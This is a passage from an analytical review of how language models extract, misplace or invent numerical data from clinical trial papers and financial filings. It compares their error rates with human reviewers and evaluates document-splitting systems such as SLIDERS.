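Missing values made up 87.8% of all errors, wrong values 10.3%, vague answers 1.2% and wrong units 0.7%. Li and colleagues label all errors except missing values "hallucinated", but the models did not necessarily invent them. In one case, a model gave the share of men among all patients (10%) instead of the share in the intervention group (5%). Gemini scored the extracted values against the answer key without access to the paper, so the study does not show how many of the wrong values were invented and how many were real numbers taken from the wrong place.

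With newer systems, too, fewer errors tend to mean more omissions. Xie and colleagues tested several on 195 results from ten reviews, counting a result as correct only if all four or six of its figures matched. Manalyzer, a system built for meta-analysis, had a precision of 98% but found only 32% of the results. The published rates imply that MetaRigor returned 199 results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, of which 170 were correct, and 144 with GPT-6.1 Terra, of which 134 were correct. Switching to GPT-6.1 Terra therefore cut the number of wrong results from 29 to 10 but also lost 36 correct ones.

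These scores are far above the score of zero for full records in Tan and D'Souza's test, but this task was easier. The systems received a list of the exact results to look for, and most were simple counts of patients. Tan and D'Souza asked for every association in a paper without listing them.

Older research gives little idea of how often models omit values from full papers. Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, found 117 publications on automated extraction up to 2024, only 30 of which used full texts. The rest used titles and abstracts, which leave out most of a trial's figures. Schmidt and colleagues also found that the reporting of recall had worsened since researchers began using language models.

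### From one mismatched result to the final report

Xie and colleagues also traced extracted values through the statistical analysis to the finished report. They ran four systems on seven published reviews. One review needed the number of deaths at 90 days from SELECT2, but OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, used the number of deaths in hospital.

| SELECT2 deaths | Treatment | Control | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
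|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day 90 (correct) | 68 of 177 | 71 of 171 | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.20) | 57.8 |
| In hospital (used by OpenHands) | 42 of 178 | 44 of 174 | 0.93 (0.65 to 1.35) | 28.4 |

The ratios and weights here follow from the method above. The risk ratio is almost the same in both rows, so a reviewer who checked only for plausibility would not notice the mistake. But the mistake halves the trial's weight, which shifts the pooled estimate towards the other trials. It also lowers the reported death rate among treated patients from 38% to 24%. The supplementary table of the final report still presented the hospital deaths as deaths at 90 days.

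An error in the data taken from another stroke trial, RESCUE-Japan LIMIT, would have affected the risk ratio directly. The review needed the number of treated patients who had died or required constant care at 90 days, which was 36. The system meta-pipe reported 58 and used it in the statistics and the material for the report. If the other three figures in the calculation were right, the trial's risk ratio came out at 1.61 times the correct value. An error of that size would turn a ratio of 0.75, which favours the treatment, into 1.21, which counts against it. Xie and colleagues do not explain where the 58 came from, so it could be an invented number or a misattributed one.

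Omissions can also persist into the final output. For one outcome, OpenAI's Codex agent returned results from only one of six studies. That was too few to pool, so the system could not complete its assessment of how certain the evidence was.

Accurate extraction did not guarantee an accurate manuscript. The table below gives the share of stated facts that were correct in the extracted data and in the manuscript.

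| System | Extracted data | Manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| Codex | 88.2% | 50.7% |
| OpenHands | 85.8% | 53.8% |
| meta-pipe | 85.3% | 77.2% |

The four systems were about equally precise at the extraction stage but differed widely at the manuscript stage. Wrong numbers cannot explain the whole gap, because the systems also had to judge the quality of the studies and the certainty of the evidence between the two stages. The test covers only seven reviews, and the team that built MetaRigor also designed it.

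A model can discard a correct result when it writes its final answer. Xie and colleagues tested how the model rated the certainty of evidence without MetaRigor's explicit task instructions. The model called a calculator eight times and received the correct rating each time, but replaced four of the eight with wrong ratings in its final answer.

### How often people get the figures wrong

Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found six studies of human extraction and reported error rates of up to 50%. The 50% rate comes from a 2005 study by Jones and colleagues, in which a statistician checked a set of Cochrane reviews and found errors in half of them, so it is the share of reviews with errors rather than the share of extracted numbers that were wrong.

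A 2010 study by Horton and colleagues counted individual items instead. Reviewers made errors in about a quarter of them, with roughly 14% to 16% of items inaccurate and 10% to 12% missing. More experienced reviewers did no better. The reviewers made somewhat more wrong entries than omissions, whereas the models that Li and colleagues tested mostly left values out. Numbers may be harder to extract than other items, as the protocol *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* mentions pilot data in which errors were most common in numerical results.

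Review teams often try to catch mistakes by having two people extract the same data. In a 2006 comparison by Buscemi and colleagues, one person working with a checker made about a fifth more errors than two people working independently. In a larger trial, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), 100 postgraduate students extracted counts of side effects. Working alone, they made errors in 64.7% of the drug trials and 59.9% of the other trials. After cross-checking, they still had errors in 44.9% and 39.5%. These rates are per trial, not per figure, and professional reviewers might do better than students.

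Published reviews contain such errors too. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked reviews of side effects against the original trials. A letter about the study, *Reporting of adverse events in clinical trials*, reports extraction errors in as many as 85% of reviews.

The effect of these errors on conclusions is less clear. In 2007, Gøtzsche and colleagues re-extracted two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two effects was off by more than 0.1 standard deviations. They recalculated ten of the affected meta-analyses, and in seven the pooled effect was also off by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Jones and colleagues found that errors changed the pooled results but never a review's conclusions. A small shift is most likely to change a conclusion when the interval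 ends close to 1, as in the imaginary heart-attack trials.

Some recent AI results look better than these human rates. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, human reviewers checked 1,075 AI-extracted fields and found 92.8% of them accurate, including 94.6% of effect estimates and 91.3% of confidence intervals. Comparing these results with human extraction from trials is not fair, because the values came from published meta-analyses, whose main results are usually easier to find than the group figures in a trial paper.

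### Scoring models against an imperfect answer key

Errors in the human answers used to score a model distort its results, though researchers often call these answers the "gold standard". If the human answers are wrong for 10% of values, a model that makes no mistakes scores only 90%. A model that makes the same mistakes as the human reviewers scores higher than it should.

A model's answer sometimes differs from the answer key because the paper offers several reasonable answers. In *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, Carroll and colleagues (2013) compared three reviews of hip replacement that had used the same eight studies. Taking their own review as the reference, they found that the other two had chosen a different result in 8% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome and the review, and had recorded a figure inaccurately in 8% to 17%. The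 pooled risk ratios differed by only 0.01 to 0.05.

People seem to agree much more often when they know exactly which result to extract. In a 2009 study by Tendal and colleagues, pairs of reviewers arrived at effects within 0.1 standard deviations of each other for only 53% of trials. The two researchers who prepared the MetaRigor key had a list that specified the comparison, population, outcome and time point of each result, and they agreed on 816 of 828 figures before discussing any differences. The two tasks differ in other ways, and two people can agree on a wrong answer, but the contrast suggests that vague requests cause much of the disagreement.

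Tan and D'Souza had only one expert prepare their answer key and argue that factual extraction needs no second person. That is hard to accept given the error rates for human extraction. Mistakes in the key probably lowered the models' scores, especially for long records in which every field had to match, but they are unlikely to explain the whole drop in scores from single properties to full records.

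One remedy is to recheck the paper whenever the model and the human answer key disagree. Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026), in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, did this for categories rather than numbers, such as whether a study shared its data. Two people had labelled each article independently, and an expert had settled their differences. When the expert rechecked 181 labels, 41 of the human answers were wrong. The team had picked items on which the model did badly, so the human error rate across all labels was probably lower. Systems such as EviSearch, which link each extracted value to a page, make these rechecks easier, but checking only disagreements still misses every error that the model and the key share.

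## Why models invent or misplace numbers

Models seem to misplace numbers mainly because long documents contain many similar figures, and the labels that distinguish them are easy to lose. Models are most likely to invent a number when they have to give an answer that the document does not contain. Weak arithmetic and figures remembered from training matter less in the leading models, at least when the right figures are in the prompt.

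### Long prompts and rival figures

A model can get a figure wrong even when the right one is in its prompt, and this tends to happen more often as the prompt grows. The cause could be length itself, or that longer documents contain more figures that resemble the right one.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of length by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short problems that models could already solve. They also had the models recite the facts to check that the models could still find them. In prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited the facts perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

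Even blank space caused errors. One prompt contained the facts x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a request for x3. The model repeated the facts and worked out that x2 is 100, but then answered that x3 could not be found because x2 was unknown.

The leading models of the time lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added three numbers from a list of 50 without a mistake when the prompt contained 30,000 spaces, while Llama's accuracy on that task dropped by 48%. Claude's published scores are hard to interpret because they are identical for adding numbers and writing code at every length, which looks like a copying mistake.

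The other explanation, rival figures, follows from how a model uses its prompt. A model contains many attention heads, which are small components that set how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. A head gives every token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of the right figure = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^t over all other tokens)

Here s is the score of the right figure and t is the score of any other token. If the right figure scores 10 and 1,000 unrelated tokens score 0 each, the right figure gets 96% of the attention. If the prompt also contains one similar figure that scores 10, that share falls to 49%.

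*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared the two explanations on five small open models. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. When the rest of the prompt was unrelated text, four of the models answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, and one of the four stayed in that range up to 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of sentences about other secret codes, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more.

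Nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same thing. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were 97% to 100% accurate without such sentences and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one. Attention on the right sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, and length for only 2% to 8%. Liu measured attention but did not change it, so this is a correlation.

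The drop in accuracy overstates the danger for real documents. The rival sentences are worded exactly like the right one, so nothing in the prompt shows which code is correct, and any model would have to guess. In a filing, a year or a company name usually distinguishes two similar figures. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, gave six larger models only the facts needed to answer questions about company filings, and 99.5% of the answers were correct. When the prompt also included other real facts from the same filing, bringing it to about 1,700 words, accuracy was 99.8%.

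Models are more likely to pick the wrong figure when the differences between similar figures are less obvious. In the financial conversations used to test *TrackMem* (2026), a memory system for chatbots, people mention most amounts several times, as plans, revisions or the other speaker's figures. When Gemini received the whole conversation, it often picked an amount that a speaker had since replaced, and it did worse than with the excerpts the memory system selected. A model that reasons before answering did better with the full conversation.

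Liu also questions an experiment in which Du and colleagues hid the filler from the models' attention but kept the distance between the facts and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding numbers still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 hidden tokens, which seemed to prove that length alone does harm. But when Liu hid filler in the secret-code test, accuracy fell to about 50%, although the same filler did no harm when the model could see it. Models probably never encounter such gaps in training, so the hidden-filler result is weak evidence of how they handle ordinary long documents.

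Length may still hurt when a model has to reason about what it finds. Liu found that adding 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced a small model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of ordinary text reduced it only to 57.5%. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), irrelevant text greatly reduced accuracy on questions that require combining facts from several passages, but had little effect on questions about a single passage.

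Other tests found lower accuracy with longer prompts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that most models checked facts less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000, even though the evidence was always present. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, fell from 93.5% on prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, though the longer prompts had different questions, which may have been harder. All three models in a related test made the least use of facts near the middle of the prompt, whereas GPT-4 favoured the opening pages when summarising annual reports.

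### Tables that lose their labels

Before a model can read a filing or a trial paper, a program usually has to convert the file to plain text. In a web page, markup identifies every row and cell of a table. A PDF often stores only characters and their positions on the page, so the program has to work out from the layout which numbers form a column.

A simple conversion of the Brandt Tools table would produce the line "Revenue 48,620 45,110". The years and the words "thousands of dollars" are in earlier lines. If a program splits the text just above the revenue line, the model receives two revenue figures without a year or a unit. Also, if a row has no value for 2025 and the conversion drops the empty cell, the 2024 value moves into first place and looks like the 2025 figure.

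Du and Tang measured how much the presentation of a filing affects models' accuracy. They asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, the same 432 questions about total assets, net income and three financial ratios while changing what the models received from the filing. An answer counted as correct only if the model also cited the facts behind it.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
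|---|---|
| Passages found by keyword, without table structure | 47.2% |
| Passages with table rows and cells preserved | 58.8% |
| All XBRL facts from the filing | 94.2% |
| Only the facts needed, as text | 99.5% |
| Only the facts needed, as XBRL | 99.6% |

Search failures explain part of the gap, because about 17% of the prompts with passages lacked a fact needed to answer the question. But this share was almost the same with and without table structure, so most of the 11.6-point difference between the first two rows probably comes from preserving that structure.

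Preserving the structure also led to more wrong answers. The share of cases in which the models had the necessary facts but declined to answer fell from 22.5% to 3.4%, while the share in which they gave a wrong value rose from 10.2% to 19.4%. The models attempted more questions because the tables were easier to read, and they got many of the extra ones wrong.

Once the model had the right facts, it did about as well with plain text as with XBRL tags, provided each figure came with its label. The experiment is strong evidence about common items in HTML filings, but it did not cover PDFs, scanned pages, footnotes or trial papers, where a program has less markup to work with and may lose more of the labels.

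### Remembered figures

Models memorise some real figures during training. *Profit Mirage* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 2,000 questions about financial markets in 2022 and early 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing share price was on a given date, and found that they had memorised many of the answers. If a company later restates its revenue, a model could therefore report the memorised figure instead of the new one in the filing.

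Some attention heads rely more on the text in the prompt and others rely more on memory, but switching off the second group may not solve the problem. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research in which heads changed roles after small changes to the conflict between prompt and memory, so adjusting one head is not a reliable way to make a model follow the document.

Experiments differ widely on how often models answer from memory when it conflicts with the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in a passage, and models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, and the models followed the passage 96% of the time. The later passages were more convincing, which may explain the difference.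 Models also relied less on memory when they received more text containing the answer. In a 2022 study with 50 to 100 passages per question, they gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

Du and Tang used figures from filings to test whether models rely on memory. They changed the figures behind 99 questions and recalculated the answers. In one version of the test, they also included the original figures, labelled as belonging to another period, unit or part of the company. A model that relied on memory would tend to choose these familiar figures. The models gave the recalculated answer 99.5% of the time when the original figures were included and 99.7% when they were not.

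Memory therefore seems to cause few errors when the prompt contains a clearly labelled figure. It could matter more in a full filing, where a model may fail to find the figure and use one from memory instead. Models may also add unrequested background details from memory, perhaps including some of GPT-6 Astra's true but unsupported claims in *AgenticFinBench*.

### Figures the model has to calculate

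A model often has to find several figures and combine them correctly to state a growth rate or a profit margin. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FAITH* by removing numbers from sentences in annual reports. They gave 16 models each sentence, the sentences around it and the report's tables, and asked for the missing number. Some of the numbers appeared in a table, and others had to be calculated.

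The test has a smaller set of 300 numbers, which people sorted by type of calculation, and a larger set of 2,406, which were sorted by the models' descriptions of how they found the answer. Each cell below gives accuracy on the smaller set, then on the larger one.

| Model | One table cell | One measure compared, e.g. across years | Two measures | Three or more measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% / 91.8% | 91.4% / 94.0% | 95.5% / 96.3% | 75.0% / 90.0% |
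| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% / 97.0% | 93.1% / 82.6% | 81.8% / 94.1% | 37.5% / 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% / 91.1% | 87.9% / 90.4% | 72.7% / 77.8% | 37.5% / 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% / 73.5% | 34.5% / 76.1% | 45.5% / 81.5% | 37.5% / 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% / 34.7% | 36.2% / 40.9% | 31.8% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 10.0% |

In these results, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.0% on simple lookups and 95.6% on the whole of the larger set. The scores near zero, on calculations with several variables, came from weaker models such as Llama. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) misquotes the results as showing that top models fall from 95.6% on simple lookups to nearly zero on such calculations.

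The two sets also contain too few hard calculations to measure how well the leading models do on them. The last column covers only 8 numbers in the smaller set and 10 in the larger. Claude got 3 of the 8 and 8 of the 10 right.

Scores on the larger set don't fall steadily as the calculations get harder. For example, Gemini did slightly better with two measures than with one table cell. The sorting method may have contributed to this, because it used only descriptions from models that had found the right answer. It left 20 numbers without a type, and the published scores imply that every model got them wrong. Claude's 82.6% is probably a misprint, since its overall score implies about 96%.

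One example shows why choosing the inputs can be harder than the arithmetic. A report said that a fund had bought 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The missing number was the price of the fund's share, $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million, which ignores the mortgage. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used the table, which listed $7.2 million as an 18.1% share of the debt. It calculated a total debt of $39.7 million, subtracted this from the purchase price and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million. (Without rounding along the way, the result is $20.1 million, so Gemini was a little lucky to match the report exactly.)

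In *FAITH*, Llama 3.3 70B often found the right figure but left out its scale, for example by writing "$150" instead of "$150 million". Zhang and colleagues estimate that correcting this mistake alone would raise the model's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

More recent results also suggest that finding the inputs is the main difficulty. In Du and Tang's experiment, models that received only the necessary facts answered 99.5% of all questions correctly, even though three of the five kinds of question required a ratio. In *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (2026), a system that searched for passages answered 25.6% of 492 financial questions exactly. Accepting close answers raised this to 31.1%, so most of the wrong answers were far off. The paper attributes these errors to wrongly chosen inputs, though a wrong formula would have the same effect.

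Layout can make the inputs harder to find. Panda cites *FinSheet-Bench*, a 2026 test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 48.6% on complex spreadsheets.

### Pressure to give an answer

In many extraction systems, the model fills in a form, and some forms require a number in every field. A program can enforce this by blocking every token that does not fit. Suppose a form has a field for Brandt Tools' 2023 revenue, which is not in the table. The model might give "not reported" a probability of 90% and spread the other 10% over various figures. If the field accepts only digits, the program blocks "not reported" and the model must output one of the figures.

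Scoring can have a similar effect during training. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, while a blank scores none. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and guessing scores better than a blank only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The argument doesn't establish how much of real models' guessing comes from such tests.

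Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models answer when they should decline. Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, generated the documents from a database and so knew exactly which facts they contained. The test included questions about entities that appeared in no document and about details that a particular document left out.

Even under the best settings for each model, many of the 35 open models gave an answer anyway. In prompts of 32,000 tokens, the best model answered 1.19% of these questions and the median model about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that Roig tested answered more than 10%. GLM 4.6 rose from 7% to 70%. Longer prompts contained more documents, so the increase could come from length, similar entities or both.

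A model that was good at finding facts could still give an answer when the facts were missing. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but it also answered 53% of the questions it should have declined. Roig counts all of these unwarranted answers as fabricated, though some may be misattributed, because a model can take a real value from the wrong document.

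The models in Du and Tang's experiment were better at declining. Their answer form included an explicit option to decline, and all six models used it every time they were given no facts. This is an easy case, however, because the prompt contains no similar figure to copy. An effect of required fields is plausible, but neither experiment measured it by comparing a form that allows blanks with one that does not.

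### Fine-tuning on financial text

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often to suit it to one field. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether this makes financial summaries more reliable. They trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They trained another on those examples plus about 500 questions on financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

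All three models then summarised 240 short texts, half of which contained no amounts of money or other absolute quantities. A program looked for unsupported statements at three levels of difficulty:

| What the program looked for | Original model | Trained on writing | Also trained on questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
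| The same, only for texts without amounts | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Claims that imply a quantity, such as "stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The second row is the most reliable, because if a text contains no amounts, any amount in its summary must come from somewhere else. In one of these texts, Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142%. The original model repeated this correctly, but both trained models replaced it with revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 13% or 11%.

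The trained models had apparently learned stock phrases. The model with the most varied training wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, whatever the text was about. The other model wrote "operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries.

The remaining rows are less reliable because the program also flagged correct statements. It marked 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings with amounts, although Li and Liu found that the flagged figures were in the filings. It also flagged faithful paraphrases as vague claims, which explains the original model's 17.9%. (The abstract gives 98% for the last model in the first row, but the detailed results give 90.8%.)

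Li and Liu also tested arithmetic, using a separate version of the model trained only on calculations. When allowed to output only the result, this version came within 1% of the correct answer on 32% of 50 problems, while the original model got none right. The original model rarely invented amounts despite being bad at arithmetic, so poor arithmetic cannot explain the invented amounts in the other summaries.

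In the second row, the model whose training included calculations invented amounts slightly less often than the one trained only on writing. This conflicts with Li and Liu's conclusion that training on calculations makes invention worse. The study shows that narrow training can teach a small model to insert figures habitually, but not that all financial training has this effect. Fin-R1, another model trained for finance, had the highest accuracy on single passages in *Fin-RATE*.

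### Which causes persist in better models

| Cause | Errors it can produce | In better models |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | omissions, miscalculated and invented numbers | smaller effect, but the best current models are untested |
| Rival figures | misattributed numbers, especially wrong period, entity, measure or scope | persists |
| Lost table labels | wrong unit, period or measure, and omissions | persists |
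| Remembered figures | invented numbers, or old figures given for a new period | rare when a labelled figure is in the prompt |
| Calculations | wrong arithmetic, or correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs | arithmetic much better, choice of inputs still a problem |
| Pressure to answer | invented or misattributed numbers | varies widely between models |
| Narrow fine-tuning | invented numbers | tested only on a small model |

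In most of the NumTrace errors, the model attaches a correct value to the wrong label, such as the wrong year or unit. A better model can choose more carefully between similar figures, but it cannot recover a year or unit that the conversion removed. At best, it can decline to answer, and current models differ in how often they do this.

It is less clear how much input length alone still matters, because Du and colleagues, Liu and Roig all tested models older or much smaller than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

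## Splitting a request and a document into smaller extraction tasks

Splitting a task helps most when the answer depends on figures scattered across a long document or many documents. When a whole filing fits in a model's input and the task requires only a figure or two, several systems that split the document do worse than a model that reads it all at once. Results also depend heavily on how a system recombines the pieces, because every split can separate a figure from its labels.

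### Sub-queries and chunks

A system can split the request, the document or both. Splitting the request into sub-queries mainly reduces omissions and wrongly chosen inputs. In tests by Li and colleagues, naming the wanted outcomes in the prompt raised recall by almost 15 points.

*DocDancer* (2026) compares how two models calculated advertising expense as a share of revenue from a 73-page document. One searched by keyword, mistook a marketing expense for the advertising expense and answered 0.122. The DocDancer model looked up advertising expense ($714.3 million) and revenue ($6,779.5 million) separately and correctly answered 0.105. The models were also trained differently, so the separate lookups may not explain the whole difference.

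Splitting the document means giving the model one chunk at a time. The model can then process documents longer than its context window, and each prompt leaves out many of the figures it could mistake for the right one. An average annual report splits into 8 chunks of 16,000 tokens or 32 chunks of 4,000.

| | Splitting the request | Splitting the document |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it can reduce | omissions, wrong inputs to calculations | omissions, figures from the wrong period or entity |
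| Errors it can cause | gaps and overlaps between sub-queries, inputs that don't belong together | lost headings and units, duplicates, contradictory records |

### Gaps between sub-queries

*Decomposition-Driven Multi-Table Retrieval and Reasoning for Numerical Question Answering* (2026) states that good sub-queries together cover the whole question and do not overlap, and reports that language models often break these rules when simply told to split a question. For example, ExxonMobil's debt due within a year consists of maturing long-term debt and bank loans. A system that writes a sub-query only for the maturing long-term debt will return that figure correctly but leave the bank loans out of the total.

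Sub-queries can also return figures that are each correct but shouldn't be combined. Suppose a note in the Brandt Tools report gives revenue from all operations, including a business the company is selling, as $50.2 million. One sub-query returns operating income of $7.31 million from the table, which covers continuing operations only. If another returns the $50.2 million, the profit margin comes out at 14.6% instead of 15.0%. When the model answers each sub-query separately, no step checks that the two figures cover the same operations.

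### What a cut through a table removes

Suppose a program cuts the Brandt Tools report into chunks, and one cut falls just below the revenue row of the table.

| Chunk | Text in the chunk | Record the model can extract |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Revenue rose to $48.6 million in 2025" | revenue, 2025, $48.6 million |
| B | table heading and revenue row | revenue, 2025, $48,620 thousand |
| C | rest of the table | Kessel Pumps, 12,504 |
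| D | note on all operations | revenue, 2025, $50.2 million |

Chunk C is missing the year, the unit and the measure, because "of which Kessel Pumps" refers to the revenue row above the cut. Chunk B is missing the footnote about continuing operations. A and B contain the same figure with different rounding, so a program that sums all the records would count it twice. B and D seem to contradict each other, although both are correct.

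Several systems are designed to avoid such cuts. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a system for credit analysts that keeps complex tables whole and stores the document name and page with each one. Other systems repeat the column headings in each piece of a long table. In *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026), chunks of about 30,000 characters overlap by 2,000, so a passage at the edge of one chunk also appears in the next. If two chunks give different values for a field, the system keeps both.

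Finding the right place to split a document can be difficult. The system in *FinVeriQA* (2026) divides each 10-K at its standard headings, but every heading appears in both the table of contents and the body. An early version matched the heading in the table of contents and returned only 40 characters as Nvidia's section on risks. The corrected version returned 114,916 characters. The system avoids this problem for numbers by leaving tables out of its chunks and taking the figures from XBRL.

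*Beyond Top-K* (2026) argues for leaving financial documents intact and giving a model tools to search them, because fixed-size chunks split tables that run over several pages and separate headings from the rows they apply to.

### A framework from 2023

In 2023, long documents often had to be split to fit within a model's input limit. In *Enabling and Analyzing How to Efficiently Extract Information from Hybrid Long Documents*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a GPT-3.5 model that could take in 4,097 tokens, while their financial reports averaged 59,464. Their framework split each report into segments, selected those most similar to the name of the figure it was looking for, had the model summarise them and extracted the figure from the summary.

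They averaged accuracy over tolerances from 1% to 10%. Accuracy was 53% with one segment, 70% with three and 66% with seven, so adding segments eventually reduced accuracy. Updating a single summary from segment to segment also gave 70%, while summarising the segments separately and merging the results gave 58%.

The wording of the request mattered even more. Accuracy was 39% when the request named only the measure, such as "revenue", and 70% when it also named the company and period. Part of this gain is expected, because a quarterly report contains several correct answers to a request for "revenue". The gain still shows why each sub-query needs to name the company and period as well as the measure.

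### How SLIDERS works

SLIDERS, a system from Stanford University, splits both the request and the documents, then uses a database to reunite the results. Joshi, Shethia and colleagues (2026), in *SLIDERS*, describe the following steps:

1. Rewrite the question. One version tells the model what to collect from each chunk, and another tells it how to combine the results.
2. Define the fields. From the question and a sample of the documents, the model creates a table with typed fields. Each numeric field has a fixed unit and scale, so a field in millions stores $1.23 billion as 1,230.
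3. Cut the documents. Each chunk keeps the document's title, a short description of the document and the headings above the passage.
4. Apply the relevance gate. The model decides whether the chunk contains evidence for at least one field. If not, the system skips it.
5. Extract. The model returns each value with the source passage, a reason for choosing it and a confidence rating.
6. Group. An agent standardises names and dates, then groups records that describe the same thing, such as one company in one fiscal year.
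7. Reconcile. The agent compares the records in each group with their source passages and writes edits in SQL, a language for querying and changing databases.
8. Check each edit. A second agent compares the change with what the first one intended, and the system undoes it if they differ.
9. Answer. The model queries the finished table and writes an answer that cites the source passages.

SLIDERS first collects all candidates and then chooses among them, which prevents the model from answering too early. Suppose a user asks for the second poem about the Great Wall in a collection, and the first chunk contains one such poem and the next contains two. A model that applies the original question to each chunk finds no second poem in the first chunk and returns the second poem in the next, which is the third overall. The same problem affects requests for the highest revenue or the latest figure.

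The relevance gate addresses forced answers, in which a model fills a required field with an unsupported value. Splitting makes this problem worse because most chunks don't contain the value. If only one chunk contains it and the model invents a value in 10% of the others, an annual report yields an average of 0.7 false candidates when split into 8 chunks and 3.1 when split into 32.

To test the gate, Joshi and colleagues examined 20 wrong answers. The gate had rejected 282 of the 516 chunks involved, and only one of those rejections was a mistake. This suggests that the gate rarely discards useful text, but it doesn't show how many useless chunks get through. A chunk that passes because it contains one field can still lead the model to invent a value for another. None of the published ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) removed the gate, so its effect on invented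 numbers is unknown.

In the reconciliation step, the agent sorts related records into four types. It merges duplicates, such as those from chunks A and B above, and combines records that each supply part of the answer. If two records conflict, it chooses one, generally preferring a directly quoted value to a calculated one. If they differ only because they cover different things, as B and D do, it keeps both. This works only if the records include their scope or a passage that reveals it.

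### What SLIDERS gains

FinanceBench is a set of 150 questions, each about one public filing of up to 363,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered 82.00% correctly when it read the whole filing once. SLIDERS answered 89.67% correctly, using GPT-4.1 for most steps and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for extraction.

The difference is 11 or 12 questions, which is close to what chance could produce in a test of this size. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers. People rechecked 50 answers from each system and found that GPT-4.1 had wrongly rejected four from SLIDERS. For the single reading, it had wrongly rejected three and wrongly accepted two. The grading therefore probably did not favour SLIDERS.

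The gain from splitting did not carry over to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. On FinanceBench, the model scored 84.67% when it read each filing once and 82.10% when it performed every step of SLIDERS.

SLIDERS did much better than competing systems on tasks that no model could complete in one reading. Joshi and colleagues built FinQ100 from the quarterly filings of 100 companies, about 36 million tokens. Its 25 questions are mostly about long-term borrowing, such as which company has the most. SLIDERS scored 55.22% with the GPT-4.1 models and 60.18% with Qwen3.5, while the best competing system to finish the test scored 28.87%.

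Without reconciliation, the score with the GPT-4.1 models fell from 55.22% to 35.81%. Before reconciliation, each group in the FinQ100 table averaged 5.4 rows, compared with 1.7 on FinanceBench. The more filings a system reads, the more duplicate and conflicting records it has to reconcile.

A comparison with a table that the researchers had corrected by hand shows where values went wrong. SLIDERS produced rows for about 90% of the entries in the correct table. For the 100 matching rows, the results were:

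| Outcome | Rows |
|---|---|
| Final value correct | 65 |
| Correct value extracted, but another chosen | 15 |
| Correct value never extracted | 20 |

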